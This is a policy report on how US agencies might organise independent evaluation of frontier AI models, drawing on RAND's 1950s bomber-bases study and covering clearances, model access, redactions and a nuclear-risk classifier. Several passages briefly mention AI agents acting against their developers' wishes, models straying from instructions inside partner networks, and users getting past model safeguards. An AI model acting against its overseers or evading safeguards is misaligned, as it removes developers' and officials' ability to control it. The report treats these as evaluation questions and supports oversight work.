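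METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued for 18 months, time horizons would double five times, a 32-fold increase that would bring the longest to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

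The trend may not hold. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the factor would be about six. A model that can do tasks 32 times as long also isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous. Still, tests that officials planned when they announced the center would probably be too easy by the time it opened. The center's staff, clearances and secure computers would stay useful much longer. A founding agreement should therefore specify the questions the center will study and leave the choice of tests until later.

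### Enlarge an in-house office

CAISI already tests models, so it doesn't have to wait 18 months. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, and it has no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days, and that the next director resigned after a few months.

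CAISI may get more money. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and lift the cap on hiring technical experts. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Even with $100 million, the office would be subject to federal pay and hiring rules.

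The UK AI Security Institute is an encouraging example of an office that, like CAISI, sits inside a government department. It has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to ABC News, its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. Being part of the government is therefore only part of CAISI's problem.

Independence from political leaders is harder to get. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the office will soften or withhold findings to please the AI industry.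 Others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, and an office that gained influence but lost independence would be a poor source of unwelcome news.

A statute wouldn't fully protect the office either. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees the testing of major weapons, has existed for more than four decades. GAO (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how many programs the testing office could oversee and how closely. The cuts also disrupted access to test data for about two months when work on one support contract stopped.

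### Rely on private evaluators

Private evaluators can also start quickly, since several already test frontier models. They can set their own salaries and don't answer to a federal official. However, few have staff with security clearances, and they usually depend on the developer for access to the model. Developers also generally choose who evaluates them.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. They think this is more urgent now that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. If a neutral body assigned evaluators, they would lose their main reason to please developers. But the fee system is opt-in, so the developers with the most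 to hide could decline to join.

The government can also hire or partner with a private company, as CAISI has done with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models often answered questions even after recognizing the potential for harm. That finding is useful, but the benchmark came out 20 months after the partnership was announced, which is longer than NIST took to set up an FFRDC.

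The partnership also shows how a conflict of interest can arise partway through a project. Four months after the announcement, Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. A sponsor working with a private company would need a contract that includes a conflict-of-interest rule like the one for FFRDCs and a right to end the work if the company's ownership changes.

Outside evaluators, both private and governmental, have trouble getting companies to respond. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk in those reports (86%), they found no specific, proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so. Because the reports include work by government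 institutes, the study doesn't show that private evaluators do worse. It does suggest that choosing a different evaluator won't be enough unless someone is responsible for following up on the findings.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Pay | Clearances | Computing power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing center | Probably months, if staff time is available | Above federal limits, below AI companies | Many staff already have them | Strong at the large laboratories | Little developer money at the defense centers; dependent on the sponsor |
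| New FFRDC | About 18 months to set up | Same freedom as an existing center | New staff would have to wait for them | Would have to buy or rent it | No past work to defend; dependent on the sponsor |
| In-house office (CAISI) | Already testing; growth depends on Congress | Federal limits | Possible, but subject to the federal backlog | Limited by a $10 million budget | No developer stake; exposed to political pressure |
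| Private evaluators | Already testing | Free to set it | Few staff have them | Varies; often use the developer's access | No federal boss; developers usually choose them |

An existing center is probably the best choice for the NSA's threshold and other pending decisions. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute could assess the benchmark for the Treasury or CISA, provided the center chosen did not help write it. CAISI and private evaluators could supply test results in the meantime.

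A new center would make more sense for problems that will outlast the current models, such as how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. If Commerce published its first notice in January 2027, the center might open around July 2028. Starting with the smaller version would be sensible, because Commerce could find out whether it can attract good researchers before asking Congress to pay for 700 people.

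## Frame the question: RAND's study of bomber bases

Once an agency has picked a center, the two have to agree on what the center will study. The sponsor usually arrives with a question, but it may be the wrong one. In the best-known case of analysts changing a sponsor's question, the Air Force asked RAND in the early 1950s where to put its bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, worked on the problem with Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen. They asked instead which system of bases would leave the United States with the most striking power after a Soviet nuclear attack.

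### An earlier study that the Air Force rejected

RAND had already tried to advise the Air Force on bombers. In 1950 Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, led a team that compared a huge number of possible bomber designs to find the force that would do the most damage to Soviet targets per dollar. The team favored large numbers of cheap, fairly slow turboprop planes. The Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the result.

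The Air Force ignored the study's answer partly because pilots preferred jets. But damage per dollar was also a poor measure of success, so the Air Force would have had good reason to ignore the answer even if the arithmetic was flawless. The measure leaves out the lives of aircrews, so a plan that loses many cheap planes can score well. It also treats money as the only scarce resource, when trained crews and atomic bombs were scarce too.

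Wohlstetter's team did better on this point. When it worked out how many bombers a campaign would need, it required that crews have an acceptable chance of coming home.

### How systems analysis works

Both studies used systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole alternatives by cost and effect against an opponent who reacts. *Military Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1963) divides the work into four stages. Analysts first formulate the problem by deciding what the sponsor wants to achieve, which alternatives to compare and how to measure success. They then search for data. In the third stage, which Quade calls explanation, they build a model of the problem and work out what would happen under each alternative. Finally, they interpret the results and decide what to recommend, taking account of whatever the model left out.

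An invented example shows how the choice between two systems can depend on the measure of success. System A costs 10 per bomber, and 30% of its bombers survive an attack. System B costs 15 per bomber, and 80% survive. A buys more bombers per dollar, but only bombers that survive can retaliate. Dividing each price by the survival rate gives the cost per surviving bomber, which is about 33 for A and 19 for B. With a budget of 300, the air force could buy 30 bombers under A and have 9 left after the attack, or buy 20 under B and have 16 left.

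The analysts still need to test how the answer changes with the survival rates, which are guesses about an enemy. If the attack is weaker, so that 60% of A's bombers survive while B's rate stays at 80%, A costs about 17 per surviving bomber and is the better choice. The two systems break even when 53% of A's bombers survive. That figure is often more useful to an official than the original answer, since an intelligence agency may be able to say whether the enemy could push A's survival rate below it.

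### What the team compared

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, studied the bombing force the Air Force planned for 1956 to 1961. Most of it would be B-47 jets, about 1,600 including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could hit a target up to 1,750 nautical miles from its base and return without refueling. Bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, so the Air Force planned to move nearly all its combat-ready B-47s to about 70 overseas bases when war broke out.

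If the only question is how to reach the target, bases should be as close to it as possible. The team also looked at the distance from each base to its supplies, to the best places to cross Soviet air defenses, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack the base. Moving bases closer to the Soviet Union made it cheaper to bomb but also made the bases easier for Soviet bombers to attack.

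The final comparison covered four systems that used the same bombers and the same home bases in the United States. The team estimated the cost of destroying the same set of industrial targets with each system while Soviet bombers attacked.

| System | How the B-47s would operate in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Move close to the Soviet Union and fly every mission from there | Second cheapest against a light Soviet attack; as expensive as air refueling against a heavy one |
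| Intermediate overseas bases | Move overseas but stay farther back | Worst |
| Air refueling | Fly from the United States and refuel from tanker aircraft | Far more expensive than ground refueling |
| Ground refueling | Fly from the United States and land briefly overseas for fuel | Cheapest |

Air refueling was safe but expensive, because flying farther required more tankers. Using tankers to extend a B-47's radius to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. Building, equipping and supporting an overseas refueling base added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s. In one comparison that did not yet account for attacks on the bases, an air-refueled campaign cost 3.2 times as much as a ground-refueled one.

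### What would survive

Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that even at home bases with the defenses planned for 1956, a single mass raid using 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers, the class that included the B-47. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the planes away, and losses would fall below 20%. They proposed that unidentified aircraft on the radar should trigger this evacuation automatically, at a threshold low enough to cause two or three false alarms a year, which would serve as drills.

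Evacuation wouldn't work at most of the overseas bases. About five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Bombers would return to these bases after each mission and wait there for the next, so a fairly small number of bombs could destroy most of the force that had survived the attack on the United States.

The team tried to save the overseas system with more radar, more interceptors, blast protection and wider spacing between planes. These defenses added 30% to the cost of each bomber purchased but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35%, which implies that the share of bombers that survived roughly doubled. An official who looked only at the cost per bomber purchased would probably have rejected the defenses.

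Even so, the defenses depended on the Soviet Union having few bombs. The team tested a light attack of 30 bombs and a heavy one of 120, and the heavy attack eliminated the cost advantage that overseas bases had over air refueling. Ground refueling was much less vulnerable. A bomber would spend only two or three hours on a refueling base near Soviet territory, and the Air Force could use more bases than it needed, in an irregular pattern, so that Soviet bombers would usually hit an empty runway. This lower vulnerability is the strongest part of the argument for ground refueling, because nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1956.

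The team acknowledged that the comparison had limits. It covered only bombers the Air Force already planned to buy, and most of the campaigns it considered were against industry. Overseas bases would have looked better in a campaign to slow an advancing army, where the targets change quickly.

### From the briefings to the decision

According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the study began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952, and the team finished the first phase in 1953. It wrote a short Top Secret summary and gave briefings throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. An Air Staff committee produced its own analysis of the study, dated September 1, 1953. The full report, more than 400 pages long, didn't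 appear until April 1954, after the Air Staff had heard the argument and checked it.

The Air Force agreed with the team about the problem but adopted only part of its solution. By the spring of 1954 it was planning to fly some B-47 wings from the United States and stage them through overseas bases, much as the team wanted. In the longer run it put its money into tankers. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields* (2021), RAND's own history of this work, explains that Air Force leaders worried less about the cost of air refueling because they expected, correctly, to get the money. The Soviet hydrogen bomb had also made forward refueling bases more vulnerable. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), wanted more long-range B-52s and didn't want to depend on bases abroad.

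RAND had treated money as a tight limit, but for this program it wasn't. The Air Force could still use the team's estimates of cost and vulnerability and weigh them differently. It also kept some ground refueling. Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, pointed out that most of the bomber force still couldn't attack the Soviet Union without some use of overseas areas. He was replying to a general who had wrongly cited him as an opponent of overseas bases.

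The team also criticized its own conclusions. In February 1954, two months before the full report came out, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defenses the team was recommending would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. About 150 missiles could destroy more than 80% of the strategic bombers. Three minutes' warning at best was too little for evacuation, so Wohlstetter and Hoffman turned to underground shelters, which they had rejected as a defense for the 1950s. Early missiles would often miss by two or three miles, and a moderately strong shelter cut the expected damage from one missile by a factor of about seven.

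The two men also explained that survival mattered because both sides would be tempted to strike first if each could destroy the other's force by doing so. They argued that "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation" to attack, while a protected force would be a deterrent.

By 1956 RAND was recommending some 50 measures, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defense. The staff took no position on how many bombers the country needed, but they wanted the Air Force to judge the force by what would survive an attack. RAND had used the same measure of success three years earlier, though the defenses it recommended had since changed a great deal.

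### How much credit RAND deserves

Bruce L. R. Smith, a political scientist, made the bases study a central example in *The RAND Corporation* (1966). He credits it with a major change in Air Force policy and attributes much of its success to the team's persistence in giving briefings and talking informally with officers. Some historians think the Air Force was already moving toward that change.

The 1954 report partly supports the skeptics. The Air Force already planned to fly its heavy bombers from the United States and use overseas bases mainly for staging, and SAC had an evacuation plan. Wohlstetter and colleagues attribute the recent changes in Air Force planning to the growing Soviet stockpile and don't mention their own briefings. They may have left the briefings out to be tactful, since generals are more likely to adopt a policy they can present as their own. The timing also fits Smith's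 account, because the Air Force started revising its plans for medium bombers in early 1954, after the briefings.

The study probably did more to convince the Air Force that its bombers were in danger than to determine its response. Vick and Ashby largely agree, though as RAND researchers they have some interest in the matter.

This case also doesn't show that reframing usually works. *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND*, by the political scientist Philip Green, discusses how hard it is to generalize from a single case, and this one is famous partly because RAND promoted it. RAND taught the study as a case history in a course for officials, and Quade (1964) published the lectures in *Analysis for Military Decisions*. Studies that changed the question but had no effect are much harder to find.

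### Widening a question about AI

An agency could easily ask too narrow a question about the cyber benchmark for frontier models. If it asked a center how well a model's score predicts its ability to break into networks, the center could answer correctly without telling officials how much damage attackers would do once the model was available.

In another invented example, model A finds 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and trusted partners who get the model early fix 90 before its release. Model B finds only 50, but they are in equipment that is hard to update, and the partners fix 10. A scores higher because it finds more flaws, yet releasing it leaves 10 open, while releasing B leaves 40. A real study would have to give more weight to the worst flaws and allow for flaws the partners missed. But the useful measure is the danger left after defenders respond, just as the bases team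 counted the bombers left after an attack.

The wider question also includes alternatives that a test score leaves out. Officials could give the partners more time, choose partners who can fix flaws faster, or ask the developer to guard the weights better until the fixes are done. They might also want to know whether the model stays within its instructions while working inside a partner's network, which is a question about loss of control that a test of cyber skill wouldn't answer.

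RAND's staff made a related complaint about official war games in 1956. Many games assumed that the United States would get a certain amount of warning, so the players on the Soviet side never got to look for a way around the radar. An AI evaluation has the same defect if the testers can't try to get past the model's safeguards, as a real attacker would.

Changing the question takes time, though. The first phase of the bases study took about two years, while a review of a covered model lasts at most 30 days. So a center should raise any objections to the question while the agency is still designing the benchmark. If it waits until a model arrives, it should answer the question it was asked and note what the answer leaves out.

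Analysts may also widen a question to include whatever interests them or brings in more funding. The bases team is a good model because it kept working on the sponsor's problem and ended with a recommendation about bases that the Air Force had the power to carry out. A center that wants to study theft as well as cyber skill should be able to name a decision that the wider study might change, and the sponsor is right to refuse if it can't.

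### Contract terms that leave room

RAND had unusual freedom to do this. Its original 1946 contract covered intercontinental warfare in general, except for fighting on the surface. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), the founders wanted ready access to the Air Force and as much freedom as possible to choose and pursue research goals. The bases study answered questions from the Air Staff, so the team could start it without a separate budget. The team did need a broad enough contract and a sponsor that would keep paying once the work went beyond the original questions.

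A center working on AI shouldn't count on such a patient sponsor, so it should get some of this freedom in writing. The mission statement in the sponsoring agreement is probably the most important place to do this, because the sponsor can only approve work that fits the mission. A mission of "risks from advanced AI" would leave room to study theft and loss of control, while "evaluation of cyber capabilities" might not.

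The order for each study should name the decision and the official who will make it, and let the center propose other options and a different measure of success. It could also give the center two weeks to suggest a better question and require the sponsor to accept or reject it in writing, so that there is a record of any question the sponsor turns down.

Some questions won't fit any order, so the contract should also set aside money for research that the center starts itself. RAND's Air Force center still does this. Vick and Ashby wrote their history under its program of self-initiated research, with support from the research and development provisions of its contract. A Defense Department sponsor could approve such a program as a whole once a year, instead of study by study.

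Reserving money for self-initiated research may not be enough to protect it. Under the staff-year ceiling, a sponsor with a backlog will be tempted to move people from that research to its own urgent requests. The contract should therefore reserve a minimum number of staff hours as well as a sum of money.

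## Get access to models, company data and classified information

Other organizations hold most of the evidence a center needs to analyze AI risk, so a good question and ample funding are not enough. Suppose the Treasury asks how much a new model would help someone shut down a power grid. The center has to know what foreign hackers can already do, which is classified. It also has to test the model and obtain the developer's confidential information about how the model behaved inside the company. This work requires powerful computers, secure rooms and people with clearances to work in them.

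A center that lacks access to models, company data or classified information can still produce an answer, and it may look as precise as one based on all three. A different party controls each kind of access and can withdraw it.

| Access | Who grants it | Usual agreement | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government secrets | The agency that holds the secret | A classified contract, plus a nondisclosure agreement for each person | The agency suspends a clearance or decides that someone no longer needs the information |
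| Company secrets: weights, training records, internal incidents, unreleased models | The developer | A purchase contract or a voluntary agreement | The developer withdraws or narrows it, or the government bans dealings with the company |
| Means to test: computing, secure rooms, cleared staff | The sponsor pays; security officials approve rooms and computers | The sponsoring agreement and cloud contracts | The sponsor cuts the budget or officials withdraw approval |

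A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but the agency that holds a secret must also agree that the person needs it. The most sensitive sources, such as spy satellites, have their own lists of approved people. A person can usually appeal the loss of a clearance, but usually can't appeal being left off one of these lists.

An agency can misuse its power to revoke clearances against an adviser it dislikes. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos during the war, one day before his consulting contract expired. His lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb had counted against him at the hearing. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

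### What most RAND strategists didn't know about Soviet missiles

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, but the main estimate in June 1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September, with better satellite coverage, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, though the real number was probably about four.

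RAND staff had helped to invent the satellites. Merton Davies and Amrom Katz, two reconnaissance specialists at RAND, proposed in November 1957 that satellites drop their film back to earth. But a top secret clearance wasn't enough to see the photographs. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he and most of the other strategists there hadn't known what the satellites showed. They relied largely on figures from the Air Force, their sponsor, whose estimates were among the highest in the government. When Ellsberg told colleagues the new number in the fall of 1961, many found it hard to believe.

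Ellsberg's memoir was written more than 50 years after the events, so it is weaker evidence than a list of clearances would be. A few RAND specialists in reconnaissance and Soviet forces probably did have access. But by Ellsberg's account, the people without access were mostly those who needed it most, because they advised on deterrence and the vulnerability of American bombers.

Most of their reasoning still held after the correction, but it was no longer urgent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had calculated in 1954 that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80% of the strategic bombers. Four missiles could not come close to that. By the time the estimate fell, President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, had already asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman programs. He had other reasons to want those missiles, so it's hard to say how much of the spending was due to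 the mistake.

Analysts who can't see a secret number can still work out at what values their advice would change. RAND could have told the Air Force which measures were worth buying against 10, 100 or 500 missiles, and asked someone with access to say which case applied. A center studying AI could treat the skill of foreign hackers the same way. If a model would help a mediocre team a great deal but an expert team very little, an intelligence officer can tell the decision-maker which kind of team the country faces. This works only if the analysts know that the secret exists and matters.

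### Clearances take longer than a review

In early 2025, a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations. A secret clearance took four to five months. A June 2026 Air Force Times article on the Pentagon's review of its research system still listed backlogged clearances among the problems, so the wait is probably still much longer than a month.

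A top secret clearance takes about eight months, too long for a center to get one for a specialist during a 30-day model review. Temporary clearances are faster but often don't cover the most sensitive material. In practice, a center can staff these reviews only with people who are already cleared when the review starts.

A center could get outside specialists cleared ahead of time and call on them when a model arrives. It could also divide the work, so that people without clearances test the model on ordinary software while cleared colleagues compare the results with the classified benchmark. The executive order lets officials share benchmark assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives them some discretion to do this.

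Secure computing takes planning too. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud service for information classified as secret, including nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). It set up the service with Amazon Web Services. If the service has the right chips for a frontier model, national laboratories might not have to build their own secure system for each test. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a rival developer might not want to put its unreleased model weights there.

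Even the agency at the center of the process can lose access to models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in June. This was three weeks after the executive order gave the NSA director the leading role in judging such models.

### Why weapons suppliers share their data

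In weapons programs, a center can see a company's proprietary data because the government has already negotiated access to it. When the Air Force buys a satellite, the contract requires the builder to give the government certain technical data and limits what the government may do with it. Air Force space contracts have also long included an "enabling clause" for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that runs an FFRDC for space programs. Under the clause, the builder agrees to let Aerospace's engineers see technical, cost and schedule information about the contract, much as government staff can, and to require its subcontractors to do the same. Aerospace must protect the data and can't give the builder orders.

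The special access that the acquisition rule gives FFRDCs depends on contracts like these, so it doesn't reach a company that has signed nothing.

Several AI developers are government suppliers. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). These deals provide limited access, because a purchase contract normally covers only what the government is buying. An agency that pays to use a finished commercial model gets the service and its documentation, but the company keeps the training records, internal incident reports and the next unreleased model.

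An agency could put an enabling clause in its next AI contract, naming the center and the records it may see. This is probably the best way to get company data without a new law. But the government is a minor customer for the largest developers, so a company could decide that the contract isn't worth the intrusion.

### Voluntary access under the order and through CAISI

Without such a contract, a center depends on the developer's consent. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that lets the government use a covered model can expect protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model. The order's text in the Federal Register doesn't define "access", which could mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the weights. The type of access determines which experiments a center can run. The order doesn't mention a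 right to training records, though the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

The early agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with CAISI's parent agency, NIST, are better in some ways. They cover major new models before and after public release, and don't depend on a finding by the NSA. Access after release matters because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. But these agreements are voluntary too, and a company unhappy with a test can cooperate less without formally withdrawing.

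Both arrangements give access to the government, but a research center's staff work for a contractor. A developer could reasonably object if the government shared its model with an organization the developer had never dealt with. The agreement should therefore name the center before the developer provides any model. FFRDCs are barred from competing with private firms, which should make it easier for a developer to agree.

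### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A private evaluator has had much deeper access than the order describes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

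The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR couldn't freely explore the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

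METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. That range runs from hardly any change to almost three years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. A reader would want to see the evidence that led METR to prefer a figure near two.

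Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since a list of the techniques that made research faster would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment on a question where Anthropic has a great deal at stake.

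METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, such as estimates of progress in algorithms. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions, so a private evaluator can face a form of sponsor capture too.

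The access was still worth having. METR's evaluators used a private version of the company's report for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This would have been much harder to argue from public documents.

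Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions that METR noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies are probably more secretive about what makes them fast than about weaknesses in their oversight.

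A research center could improve on METR's terms because it reports to an official. It could show that official the full evidence in a secure room and publish a shorter version, so redactions that keep information from competitors wouldn't weaken the official's decision. Developers may resist because they would have to trust the government as well as the center to keep their secrets.

### Nuclear secrets and Anthropic's models

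NNSA and Anthropic found a way to work together even though neither could show the other everything. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its model's answers about nuclear weapons would be dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. NNSA had that knowledge but didn't have the model.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Experts could ask classified questions there without revealing them to the company.

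After a year of testing, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon. As Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. To protect its users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on invented prompts instead of real conversations. NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories checked that the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic then improved it and repeated the process.

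The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only 80 or so were harmless. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, which would mean many mistakes across ordinary conversations about nuclear power, medicine and history. When Anthropic put the classifier into use, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second step that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them.

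Anthropic reported these results itself. It had to take NNSA's list on trust, and NNSA judged the invented prompts without seeing what real users ask. But research centers would do well to copy the method. A center with cleared staff could turn classified knowledge of cyberattacks into a list of warning signs that developers can use, as NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

The partnership also shows how an unrelated dispute can threaten access. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts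 with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, although nobody had suggested that anything was wrong with the nuclear work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do commercial business with it. The companies and universities that run the Pentagon's research centers are military contractors. An unpaid agreement to test a model may not count as commercial business, but a center's lawyers would hesitate before signing one. Anthropic has since lost a legal challenge to the designation, Croxton (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

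### Terms to settle before a model arrives

Thirty days is too short to negotiate access and also use it. The sponsor, the center and each developer should sign a standing agreement in advance that covers at least these points:

- What data the center will get. "Access to the model" is too vague. The agreement should say whether the center can test versions without safeguards, inspect weights, read training and incident records, and interview staff. If the developer later drops an item, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, the center should be free to tell the official who is relying on the study.
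- How long access lasts. METR's project took about 27 person-weeks. Finishing that much work in 30 days would need six or seven people full time, even if they could divide it neatly and never had to wait for data. Some questions will need access that starts during training, and the center should keep access after release to check new jailbreaks.
- What the center may publish. The developer should have a fixed number of days to request redactions and should give a reason for each. The official should get the unredacted findings, and the public version should at least describe what is missing, as METR's did.
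- Who is responsible for security. METR is a small organization, and METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A center that holds unreleased weights would be a much more attractive target, so it should test them on the developer's own machines when it can. The agreement should also say who investigates a breach and whether testing stops in the meantime.
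- How to settle disputes. A disagreement over data that lasts three weeks would use up most of a review. Each side could name a senior person who has to rule within two days, and if they can't agree, the center should report on time and explain what it couldn't see. The sponsor should also get written approval from its department for safety testing to continue if the government stops buying from the developer. A president could still override that approval, but an official would at least have to decide to end the testing.

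## Estimate the risk of events that have not happened

Even a center with full access to a model has no past AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has yet used an AI model to kill thousands of people. Nuclear strategists have a similar problem. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, when only one country had them, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a war between two nuclear powers.

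### APL's study of nuclear war

APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory, addressed this problem in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), edited by James Scouras, one of its senior scholars. The book found that existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war differed widely and rested on intuition or very simple analysis. It examined whether anyone could study the question well enough to help with policy, and which methods looked promising, rather than offering a better estimate. APL paid for the early work with money it reserves for its own research; a sponsor whose strategy depends on deterrence might never have ordered a study of how likely deterrence is to fail.

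Scouras treats risk as a combination of likelihood and consequences, and he insists on a time frame. "A 1% chance of nuclear war" means little without "per year" or "this century". He also advises against multiplying likelihood by consequences to get a single figure. An unlikely war between large powers and a more likely terrorist attack could get similar scores, although they call for different policies.

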